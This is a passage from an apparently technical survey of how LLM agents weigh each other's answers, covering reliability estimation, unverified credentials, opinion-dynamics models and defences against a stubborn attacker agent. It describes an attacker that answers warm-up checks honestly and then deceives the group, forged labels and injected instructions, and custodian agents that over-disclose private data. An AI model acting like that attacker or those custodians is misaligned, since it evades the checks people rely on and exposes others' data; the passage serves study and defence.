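When no outcomes are available, the pattern of agreement among several partners can still reveal how reliable each one is. Suppose three partners answer many two-option questions and make independent mistakes. Partners 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of them, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. For each partner, let c be twice its reliability minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two partners, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their c values, which gives

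c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and partner 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for partner 2 and 70 per cent for partner 3. Reliabilities of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the partners are mostly better than chance.

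*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general method, based on Dawid and Skene's from 1979, to estimate how reliable each language model is. The method starts by assuming that every model is right 60 per cent of the time. It then calculates how likely each proposed answer is to be correct, given which models support it, and re-estimates each model's reliability as the average probability that its answers are correct. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. For questions with at least three options, the researchers prove that the pattern of answers determines the reliabilities if the method's assumptions hold and at least three models do better or worse than chance.

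The method chooses an answer by giving each model's vote the Bayesian weight for its estimated reliability. The researchers tested it on 1,560 questions with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. A majority vote was right 63.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 75.0 per cent. Taking several samples from each model and weighting them all equally gave 71.4 per cent. Weighting by estimated reliability raised this to 76.9 per cent. Reliabilities measured from known answers gave 76.2 per cent, but the difference is too small to show which weighting is better. Most of the advantage over the best single model came from mathematics problems, where that model was weak.

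The method depends on the models making independent mistakes. Suppose partner 1 is still right 90 per cent of the time, but partners 2 and 3 are each right only 70 per cent of the time and often give the same wrong answers, so they agree on 90 per cent of questions. Partner 1's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and it agrees with each of them on 66 per cent. The same calculation now estimates that partners 2 and 3 are right 95 per cent of the time and partner 1 only 68 per cent. The best partner is ranked last because the calculation treats the agreement produced by the others' shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

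Rozza and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The excess was no smaller among models chosen for their different training backgrounds. The method worked well on this set of models despite these shared errors. When the researchers added a term for wrong answers that several models tend to share, accuracy fell slightly.

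The method can also fail outright. In an alternative version that counted each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, the estimates collapsed in 58 of 84 groups of three models. In those groups, the method rated every model as usually wrong and chose answers with little support, averaging 16 per cent accuracy. A developer can often detect this without knowing the correct answers, because the answers chosen after a collapse rarely matched the most common answer. The standard version did not collapse in any group from its usual starting point, but it was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99 per cent in answers that were right 77 per cent of the time.

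A few verified answers would show that partners 2 and 3 are less accurate than estimated. On twenty questions with known answers, each would be right about 14 times, rather than the 19 times the estimate implies. Comparing the estimates with the most common answer would not reveal this, because these two partners usually form the majority.

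## Credentials, shared identity and other claims to be trusted

A model with no record of another agent's answers may still have a description of that agent, such as the line "this agent is 90% accurate" in the model's prompt. The claim deserves weight only if whoever wrote it was honest and well informed, and if the agent could not have written it about itself.

### What a stated accuracy is worth

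A receiver that doubts a label can average over the possibilities, as in Noor and Yang's account of a doubted description. If the label gives a partner's accuracy on two-option questions as 70 per cent, but there is an even chance that the label is worthless and the partner just guesses, the partner's expected accuracy is 60 per cent (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5).

The discount can change which answer the receiver should give. A receiver that gives B a probability of 65 per cent should switch if a partner with 70 per cent reliability answers A. If the partner's reliability is only 60 per cent, the receiver should keep B and lower its probability to 55 per cent.

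This figure assumes that a partner with a worthless label guesses. If ordinary partners are right 65 per cent of the time, a worthless label leaves the receiver's estimate at 65 per cent, and the average is 67.5 per cent. If false labels come from saboteurs that always answer wrongly, the average is 35 per cent, so the partner's "A" becomes evidence for B.

A label's value also depends on which partners carry it. Suppose some partners in a system are labelled "90% accurate". Half of all the partners are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half guess, so a partner picked at random is right 70 per cent of the time.

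| How partners get the label | Reliability with the label | Reliability without it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests them; 90% of the accurate ones pass and 10% of the guessers | 86% | 54% |
| Every partner writes it about itself | 70% | no such partners |
| Every guesser writes it, and half of the accurate ones | 63% | 90% |

The developer's test makes both the presence and the absence of the label informative. A label that every partner writes doesn't help a model decide which partners to trust, and one that weak partners use more often than strong ones should lower the model's trust in partners that use it.

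A second agent can't settle whether the label is true by vouching for it, because the receiver then has two statements to doubt. Suppose the label says the partner is right 70 per cent of the time, and another agent's message vouches for it. If the label and the message each have an independent, even chance of being worthless, and the partner guesses between two answers unless both are sound, the receiver should expect the partner to be right 55 per cent of the time.

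### Seven peers with a safety credential

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reports how an unverified credential affects twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. The nine sets of questions covered line-length comparisons (with the lines drawn in text characters), school and college science, and logic puzzles. The researchers measured conformity, the share of these trials in which the model made a harmful switch to the peers' answer.

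Conformity was 13.3 per cent when no agent had a label. The researchers then described some agents as "safety-aligned" and the rest as "unaligned" or, in another version, some as "safety-audited" and the rest as "unaudited". The table shows the average of the two versions.

| The prompt's description of the receiver | Seven wrong peers with the credential | Seven wrong peers without it | Six wrong peers with it, one correct peer without it |
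|---|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| No description | 19.6% | 6.2% | 28.6% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% | 23.8% |

When the receiver had the credential, conformity rose by about ten percentage points if its peers had it too and fell by about as much if they lacked it. Both effects were smaller when the prompt didn't say whether the receiver had the credential, so part of the influence came from the receiver's resemblance to its peers. The credential also had an effect apart from resemblance, since even receivers without it followed peers who had it more often than peers who didn't.

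Yielding to seven unanimous peers can be reasonable. Suppose a receiver is 80 per cent sure of B on a two-option question, and seven peers labelled "70% accurate" all say A. If the label is right and the peers' mistakes are independent, the receiver's confidence in B should fall to 1 per cent. If there is an even chance that all seven are no better than chance, it should fall to 26 per cent. Treating each peer as independently 60 per cent accurate, the average of the two cases, would give 19 per cent. That is too low because the label is either right for all seven or wrong for all seven.

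Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so their results don't show whether a credential also makes models more willing to accept a correct answer. A safety credential might do so for a sensible reason if it makes sabotage less likely.

The effect of the correct dissenter is much harder to justify. Replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one gives the wrong answer one fewer vote and the right answer one more, yet conformity rose from 23.5 to 35.8 per cent when the dissenter lacked the credential. A receiver following Bayes' rule could respond this way only if it expected peers without the credential to be right less often than chance. The word "unaudited" gives no reason to expect that, because it means only that nobody has certified the agent. It still produced nearly the same conformity (35.7 per cent) as "unaligned" (35.9 per cent), which might suggest such unreliability.

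A dissenter with the credential lowered conformity slightly, to 20.6 per cent, but not by a statistically significant amount. People respond far more strongly to dissent. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants gave in to a wrong majority about 32 per cent of the time, but only about 5.5 per cent when one other person gave the right answer.

### Blue, green and other shared identities

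Soffer and colleagues also replaced the credential with labels unrelated to safety. In one version, the prompt assigned the receiver to Group Blue or Group Green without explaining what the groups meant. In the others, the labels described the peers as AI assistants or human participants, or as members of the receiver's own model family or the GPT family.

| Label | Seven wrong peers from the receiver's group | Seven wrong peers from the other group | Six wrong peers from its own group, one correct peer from the other |
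|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| Average with written reasoning | 8.1% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

*Conformity without labels was 13.3 per cent, or 6.7 per cent with written reasoning.*

The colours produced the largest difference between the two groups, even though a colour carries no information about accuracy and a receiver should treat Blue and Green peers alike. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, which rules out a preference for blue.

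The family label carries some information, but not enough to justify how the models responded to it. GPT models are likely to be more accurate than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, yet the models on average discounted GPT majorities. They gave more weight to majorities from their own family, but this increase was not statistically significant across the twelve models.

The drop for human majorities wasn't either. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take people seriously may protect human opinions from the discount, or that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human, so the label changes nothing. Either way, a human who correctly objected to six AI peers made the models somewhat more likely to side with those peers. The same could happen when a human reviewer's comment appears among those of several AI reviewers.

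When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, most of these effects became small or disappeared. The researchers tested safety credentials only with immediate answers, so it is unknown whether reasoning also weakens their effect. Reasoning takes computing time, so developers have a reason to switch it off. It may also make models resist correct majorities, according to a result that Soffer and colleagues cite from *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*.

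The experiments used scripted peers and a single round, and tested none of the leading models of 2026. They show that a label alone can change these models' answers, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a working system.

### When a credential is good evidence

A credential is good evidence when partners that are right about the question hold it more often than partners that are wrong. An audit of whether an agent follows safety rules may reveal something about its honesty, but it hardly tests what the agent knows about a subject such as tin. A chemistry exam tests that knowledge, but it doesn't protect against an agent that knows the answer and lies.

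When a developer describes an agent as "90% accurate", the receiver also needs to know the number of test questions to combine that figure with its own experience. In the earlier example, a cautious receiver had seen a partner answer 37 of 50 questions correctly and put its reliability at 73 per cent. Suppose it now reads that the partner scored 90 per cent in a separate test of the same kind. It should raise its estimate only to 76 per cent if that test had ten questions, but to 89 per cent if it had a thousand.

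A credential can also go out of date. If the developer replaces the model behind a partner but keeps the partner's name, the old test result applies only to the previous model. The new model may be better, but the receiver has no reason to assume it is equally reliable.

Even an accurate credential helps only if it belongs to the agent that displays it. The models in Soffer's study could not check this, because messages and labels both reached them as text in a prompt. The researchers therefore recommend authentication outside the model. For example, a program could attach labels from a register that agents cannot edit and delete any labels that agents write themselves. Authentication establishes who sent a message and which tests the sender passed, but the sender can still be wrong.

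Soffer and colleagues also recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any peer. The labels then can't affect the first round of answers, and a program can combine those answers without showing them to any agent. Without further discussion, though, the agents can't correct one another.

Deleting every label would be the simplest protection, but it would also remove good information. Whether to delete them depends on how accurate they are, as in the example with honest and dishonest partners.

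### Believing, obeying and giving access

A developer who writes "trust this agent" could mean that the receiver should believe it, obey it or share confidential information with it. Credibility is separate from both authority and access to information. For example, the receiver might believe a metallurgist about tin but share salary data only with a payroll auditor, who may know nothing about metals.

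In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied how much sensitive data one agent, the custodian, shared when another asked it for help. In one case a project manager needed only a team's total staff costs for a budget, so a reply that also listed names and individual salaries disclosed too much. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations in 19 invented scenarios, from offices to a Mars colony.

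The table shows how often the custodian disclosed more than the task required when the agents ran on AgentScope, one of three software frameworks in the study.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

These figures measure only disclosure. The custodian had no answer of its own to revise, and the experiment didn't test whether it believed the other agent's claims. A model that discloses salaries at trust 0.9 might still keep its answer of "tin" when the same partner answers "lead".

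The study's design may also explain part of the increase. Xu and colleagues defined the trust level as adjusting how strictly the custodian refuses and how much detail it gives. A custodian with looser disclosure rules will disclose more, however it interprets the word "trust". The researchers report that higher trust also made the agents more successful at their tasks, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B match its disclosure rates exactly, so the benefit is hard to judge.

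Custodians disclosed too much in 41 per cent of cases when the request was urgent or outside their normal task, but in 20 per cent when the other agent was openly malicious, for example by impersonating someone. An urgent request from an apparently friendly agent may therefore be more dangerous than an obvious false identity.

Xu and colleagues reduced disclosure without lowering the stated trust. When they split the sensitive data among several custodians, over-disclosure by Llama-3-8B at trust 0.9 fell from 71 to 38 per cent. A guardian agent that enforced the disclosure rules lowered it to 36 per cent. Developers can therefore restrict a partner's access to data and still let the receiver believe the partner as much as its record of accuracy warrants.

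### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about other agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It defines "principals" as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Another AI agent can fill one of these roles. When one Claude model directs others, they should treat its instructions as they would an operator's or user's. The directing model should treat any instructions in their replies as information rather than as instructions from a principal.

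Suppose a subagent returns the claim "lead melts first" and the instruction "enter lead as the final answer". The directing model need not follow the instruction, but it still has to decide whether to accept the claim. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement in such decisions. Claude may reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should be courteous to agents that are not its principals, but it need not follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile.

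Anthropic also instructs Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should normally give that text only the trust due to a user, though it can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious. An operator can raise the trust given to users, for example by telling Claude to believe what they say about their occupation.

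The exception for caution makes sense for instructions, because Claude could follow a request not to swear no matter who sent it. Extending the exception to warnings about other agents would be risky. A forged note that a partner is "unaudited" looks like a call for caution, but in Soffer's experiments, describing a correct dissenter with that word made its input do more harm than good.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the Spec is a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Each instruction has an authority level. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe alternative (OpenAI, 2025). According to Soffer and colleagues, who consulted the December 2025 edition,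 OpenAI also treats the outputs of tools and subagents as information.

Soffer and colleagues point out that both companies explain which agents a model should obey, but not how much weight it should give another agent's answer when that answer differs from its own. No general document could give a figure, because the right weight depends on the partner and the question. But the companies could extend the rule about unverified identity to unverified accuracy, so that a model gives no extra weight to a credential its partner could have written itself.

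## How trust weights shape the opinion of a group

An agent can judge each of its partners well and still be misled by the group, because its partners also listen to one another. Over several rounds, an opinion can reach an agent directly, through other agents, or as a repetition of something the agent said earlier. In a trust matrix, each agent has a row listing the weight it gives to every opinion in the group, including its own. Mathematical models of group opinion use this matrix to calculate where the discussion will end.

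### Repeated averaging

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot had every agent replace its opinion in each round with a weighted average of all current opinions:

new opinion of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives j × current opinion of j)

The weights in each row add up to 1. An opinion can be an estimate of some quantity or, as here, the probability that a claim is true.

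Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.9 and agent 2 at 0.7. Each gives weight 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to the other and 0.1 to a third agent, which always answers 0 and gives the other two no weight. After one round, agent 1 is at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.73, and agent 2 is at 0.71. The mean of agents 1 and 2 falls by a tenth of its value each round, so it drops from 0.80 to 0.28 in ten rounds and approaches 0.

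The other agents converge on the third agent's opinion even though they give it only a tenth of their weight. Its message contains nothing new after the first round, but they average it in again each time. Cutting its weight to 0.01 only delays the convergence, so that the mean takes 69 rounds to halve instead of 6.6.

If the third agent listened too, giving 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each of the others, the group would agree on 0.67. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, set out the general rule. Agents reach consensus if a chain of trust leads from every agent to every other and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own opinion. They end on a weighted average of their first opinions, in which each agent's share of influence satisfies

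share of agent j = sum over all agents i of (share of i × weight i gives j)

An agent therefore gains influence when influential agents trust it. Here the third agent has one sixth of the total influence, and the other two have five twelfths each.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 began at even odds and reached 0.9 and 0.7 from independent evidence. Combining that evidence with Bayes' rule would put both at 0.95, but averaging puts them at 0.80 if no other agents are involved. Averaging makes sense if the two opinions are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but it wastes information if each agent knows something the other doesn't.

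### When averaging finds the truth

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010) that, as a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth exactly when the most influential agent's share of influence shrinks to zero. They assume that each agent's first opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero.

A group can fail this test if it forms a star network, in which everyone talks only to a central hub. Suppose each outer agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the hub, while the hub gives half to itself and splits the rest evenly among the outer agents. The hub then has half of the total influence, whether there are ten outer agents or a thousand, so half of its error stays in the consensus. With equal influence, a group of a thousand would reduce the typical error to about 3 per cent of a single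 agent's.

The condition concerns only the weights, so meeting it doesn't correct mistakes that all the members share. If every first opinion is too high by 0.1, any weighted average of them is also too high by 0.1. Language models often share mistakes, so adding agents can make a group more stable without making it more accurate.

### Anchoring to first opinions

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990), let agents keep returning to where they started. With an anchoring weight a, the rule becomes

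new opinion = a × first opinion + (1−a) × weighted average of current opinions

This is DeGroot's rule when a = 0, and the agent never changes its opinion when a = 1. The table shows the mean opinion of agents 1 and 2 over time when the third agent keeps saying 0.

| Rounds | No anchoring | Anchoring weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
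| End | 0 | 0.57 |

With anchoring, the two agents don't fully converge. Agent 1 settles at 0.59 and agent 2 at 0.55, so both still consider the claim more likely true than false.

The formula has no term for who is right, so anchoring prevents a harmful switch if the third agent is wrong but also prevents a corrective one if the third agent is right. In the second case, the group keeps its mistake however long the discussion lasts.

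Anchoring also makes the other agents' final opinions depend on the weight they give the third agent, which otherwise affects only how soon they reach 0. If agents 1 and 2 are anchored and reduce that weight from 0.1 to 0.01, adding the difference to the weight they give each other, they end at 0.77 instead of 0.57. A good estimate of a partner's reliability is therefore of lasting use only to agents that continue to use some of their own evidence.

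### Ignoring distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, agents listen only to opinions close to their own. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues (2000) had agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold ε (epsilon), each moves towards the other:

new opinion = own opinion + step × (partner's opinion − own opinion)

In one rule, two agents each move toward the other's opinion by at most half the difference between them, but neither moves if that difference exceeds a threshold ε. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause (2002) instead had every agent take the plain average of all opinions within ε of its own. Both rules can leave a group in separate clusters that no longer influence each other.

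Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a threshold of 0.5, the agents at 0.9 and 0.7 ignore the one at 0 and average their own two opinions, so both settle at 0.8 after one round.

With a threshold of 0.75, agent 1 still starts too far from the third agent to be influenced by it directly, but agent 2 starts close enough. After one round, agent 1 is at 0.80 and agent 2 is at 0.53. After two rounds, they are at 0.67 and 0.44, which brings agent 1 within range of the third agent too, and both then converge to 0. Agent 1's filter failed because the third agent influenced it through agent 2.

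Distance between opinions is also a poor guide to reliability. An agent that is confidently wrong ignores the partners that could correct it and accepts small errors close to its own view without question.

### How far language models follow these formulas

Yazici and colleagues tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds over networks of different shapes. In the system prompt, the researchers told some agents to give their own previous opinion 80 per cent of the weight and others to give it 60 per cent, with the rest split evenly among their neighbours. Another model scored each message on a scale from "against" to "for".

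DeGroot's formula predicted how fast the agents would agree but not which opinion they would settle on. Disagreement shrank at about the rate the trust matrix implied, and faster in better-connected networks. The formula predicted the correct category of final opinion (for, neutral or against) 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Groups moved against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

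Removing the trust weights from the prompts roughly doubled the final spread of opinions, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore use trust weights to bring agents' opinions together sooner but still have little control over the conclusion they reach.

One way to repair the formula is to count a view the agents acquired in training as an extra participant. If each agent gives that view even a small weight, it acts like the third agent in the example, which never changes its opinion and repeats it every round. The first opinions then lose their influence, as they did in these discussions. Yazici and colleagues also suggest that the bias comes from training, though they did not test this.

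He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, estimated anchoring directly. Five copies of one model, each with a different starting stance, discussed an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The researchers scored the tone of each message numerically and found the trust matrix and anchoring weights that best reproduced the sequence of scores. The last column applies each model's average anchoring weight to the three-agent example.

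| Model | Estimated anchoring weight | Where agents 1 and 2 would settle on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Small differences in anchoring can therefore determine whether a group ends above or below 0.5. The formulas fitted DeepSeek V3 very well and Mistral Large worst, so Mistral's figure is the least reliable.

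The individual trust weights are much less certain. The method has to estimate 25 numbers from 95 updates, which come from five agents over 20 rounds. Once the agents agree, any set of weights gives the same average, so the later rounds reveal little about who trusts whom. In a mixed group of five different models, DeepSeek V3's estimated weight for Qwen2.5 was 0.76 under DeGroot's model and zero under Friedkin and Johnsen's. The prompts also differed, because only the Friedkin-Johnsen setup kept reminding agents of their first opinions, so the two models' fitting errors can't show which formula is better.

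In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) set the weights themselves and had seven agents judge whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true or false. A program combined each agent's verdict with those of its neighbours, weighting every verdict by the confidence stated by the agent that gave it. The program also multiplied the agent's own verdict by a setting, α (alpha), and each neighbour's by 1−α. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which was right on 70 per cent of the claims without discussion.

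| Setting α | Accuracy, two neighbours each | Accuracy, six neighbours each | Rounds to agreement, six neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 2.9 |

A setting of 0.75 most often did best across models and networks. The program adds up the neighbours' verdicts instead of averaging them, so the share of weight an agent gives itself depends on how many neighbours it has. Among equally confident agents, a setting of 0.75 makes that share 60 per cent with two neighbours and 33 per cent with six. The standard errors may be as large as 9 percentage points, so the gap between 0.75 and 1 could be chance.

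At α = 1 the program gives the neighbours' opinions no weight, yet the agents still agreed after about three rounds, probably because they also read their neighbours' reports in their prompts. A formula outside the model can limit a peer's influence only if the model doesn't also receive the peer's message another way.

Denser networks agreed sooner and were usually more accurate, but they also produced more mistakes that every agent held with high confidence. In star networks, the quality of the hub mattered most. With a mixed set of outer agents, a GPT-4o hub was right 82 per cent of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77 per cent. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81 per cent of the verdicts from outer agents running GPT-3.5 and 69 per cent from those running GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards agents running the same model, but two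 copies of a model would also agree more often without influencing each other.

None of these formulas allows the content of an opinion to affect how persuasive it is, but Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* that it does. In their debates, agents moved towards agreement with the statement because they accepted opinions that favoured it more readily than ones that opposed it. They didn't ignore distant views, as bounded confidence requires, or accept everything they heard. Fallacious arguments also swayed them. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), which seems to describe the same experiments, used 140 agents, who debated whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced.

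Separate camps can still survive if agents are connected mainly to others who share their view. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) reports this result from simulations that varied how likely like-minded agents were to be connected. Contact between the camps helped opinions converge, though the pattern also depended on the language model. Part of the division comes from a rule chosen for the simulation, which moved an agent one step away from any view it rejected.

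Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured such movements without imposing a rule. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters took part in 73,080 exchanges about true and false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. For each exchange, Dhayalkar calculated

realised weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion)

Averaging requires a weight between 0 and 1. The models sometimes went beyond every opinion they had seen, and sometimes moved away from the peer, which makes the weight negative. The usual trust matrix can't produce a negative weight. Bounded confidence can't either, because it only changes which opinions an agent averages.

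A negative weight can be correct. An agent at 0.9 that hears 0.7 from a peer with independent evidence should rise to 0.95, as in the earlier calculation, which gives a realised weight of −0.27. Both agents lean the same way, so the less confident one still adds support.

The more serious problem is steady drift. If each round raises a group's mean belief in a false claim by 0.02, the group goes from 0.3 to certainty in 35 rounds, whatever its members first thought. In simulations that repeatedly applied the measured behaviour to 10,000 agents, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims. The shape of the network explained almost none of the difference between outcomes. This is consistent with experiments by Yazici and colleagues, in which the network affected how quickly agents agreed, while the model determined what they agreed on. Dhayalkar's models are small,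 however, and stronger ones may drift less on factual claims.

### One agent that never yields

The third agent in the example could be an attacker. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use Friedkin and Johnsen's model to study how much damage one such agent can do. They split the agent's own weight in two:

new belief = γ × innate belief + (1−γ) × [α × current belief + (1−α) × weighted average of peers' beliefs]

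Here γ (gamma) is the anchoring weight, and α is the agent's resistance to changing its current view. The innate belief may come from training, the system prompt or both.

The researchers ran six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, through ten rounds of discussion on multiple-choice questions. Each agent reported a probability for every option. The researchers then fitted the formula to these reports, and it accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation. When they fitted it only to the rounds through round seven and predicted the last three, it still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent.

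That is a closer match than DeGroot's model achieved in Yazici's experiments, but the test was easier. Groups usually settled within ten rounds, so predicting no change after the seventh might also have done well. The prompts also gave agents levels of stubbornness and persuasiveness modelled on the theory. Dhayalkar found that averaging can predict single steps reasonably well but still get a group's final opinion wrong, so a good fit over ten rounds is weak evidence about a longer discussion.

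Without anchoring, one agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to that opinion, even if it is neither competent nor well regarded. With anchoring, its influence depends on its position in the network. Suppose a group of six has one attacker, and each honest agent has γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 and weights its peers equally. The middle column gives the attacker's share of the honest agents' final beliefs, according to the formula. The last column gives the attack success rate that Abedini and colleagues measured, averaged over all models and settings. This rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

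| Attacker's position | Attacker's share, calculated | Attack success, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 67% | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 29% | 33% |
| Outer agent in a star | 15% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their order can be compared, and it is the same in both. The hub is powerful because the outer agents hear only from it. The success rates cover only questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present. They therefore leave out the harder questions, where doubt might make a group easier to sway.

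Three protections follow from the formula, each with a drawback. A larger honest group dilutes the attacker's influence, but it costs more to run and does little against a hub. In the example, an attacking hub keeps its 67 per cent share no matter how many outer agents join. More stubborn agents resist the attacker better but reject valid corrections, and a stubborn agent that is wrong gains influence over the rest. Lower trust in the attacker avoids these drawbacks but works only if someone can identify the attacker.

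Prompts could make most models harder to take over. Prompting honest agents to be more persuasive gave the most consistent gains, and prompting them to be both persuasive and stubborn gave the strongest protection. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six models, remained vulnerable with every prompt.

### Setting trust with questions whose answers are known

Abedini and colleagues look for an attacker by giving the group questions whose answers the system's owner already knows. The owner scores the answer each agent gives before hearing from its peers, then attaches a trust weight to every message that agent sends. The receivers are prompted to rank their peers by these weights, add up the weights behind each option, and prefer the result to a simple majority.

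In the warm-up version, agents answer ten such questions at the start, and each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80 per cent right receives 0.64, and one that gets 40 per cent right receives 0.16. The weights then stay fixed. In the spot-check version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with spot checks.

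The researchers tested these against an attacker that was wrong from the start and one that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then deceived the group. The table shows how successful the attacks were.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
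| Wrong from the start, spot checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Wrong from the start, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Honest at first, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Honest at first, warm-up and spot checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The defences worked well against the simpler attacker, except for spot checks with MiniMax-M2.5. When the attacker was patient, the warm-up was far worse than no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised attack success from 9 to 95 per cent, because the attacker's trust weight now led the other agents to trust it.

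The warm-up helps only if few enough attackers are patient, meaning that they behave well at first. For GPT-5 mini, their share must be below about 21 per cent for the warm-up to lower the average attack success rate. The break-even point is 49 per cent for Ministral-3-14B and 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B resisted attackers best without help, so the warm-up could lower its attack success rate by only 7 percentage points against the simpler attacker, but it raised the rate by 86 points against the patient one.

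Adding the weights should have limited the damage in a fully connected group. If honest agents score 80 per cent on the warm-up, each of them hears four honest peers with a combined weight of 2.56 and one attacker with a weight of 1. Yet even in this group the rate must have been at least 85 per cent, because the 95 per cent figure is an average over the three positions in the previous table. The models may have followed the most trusted peer instead of adding up the weights. A program that added the weights itself would remove that weakness.

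Spot checks repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Checks that cover only a fifth of the questions are slow to expose a deceiver, and an attacker that lies only on rare, important questions could pass nearly all the checks. The scheme also needs an owner whom everyone trusts to set the weights, so it doesn't suit an open network whose agents belong to different people.

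### When an opinion returns through others

Agents can also mislead each other without any attacker. Suppose agent A has evidence that makes a claim 80 per cent likely, or odds of 4 to 1. It tells agent B, which has no evidence and adopts the same odds. B then reports 80 per cent back to A. If A treats this as an independent opinion, it multiplies its odds by 4 and reaches 94 per cent. Two more such exchanges take it to 98.5 and then 99.6 per cent, although neither agent has found any new evidence.

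Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this kind of double counting. Their agents keep measuring an unknown quantity, and each holds both a private estimate, based on its own measurements, and an overall estimate that includes what it has heard. Agents see only one another's overall estimates. The precision of an estimate, which says how firmly the agent holds it, grows by the rule

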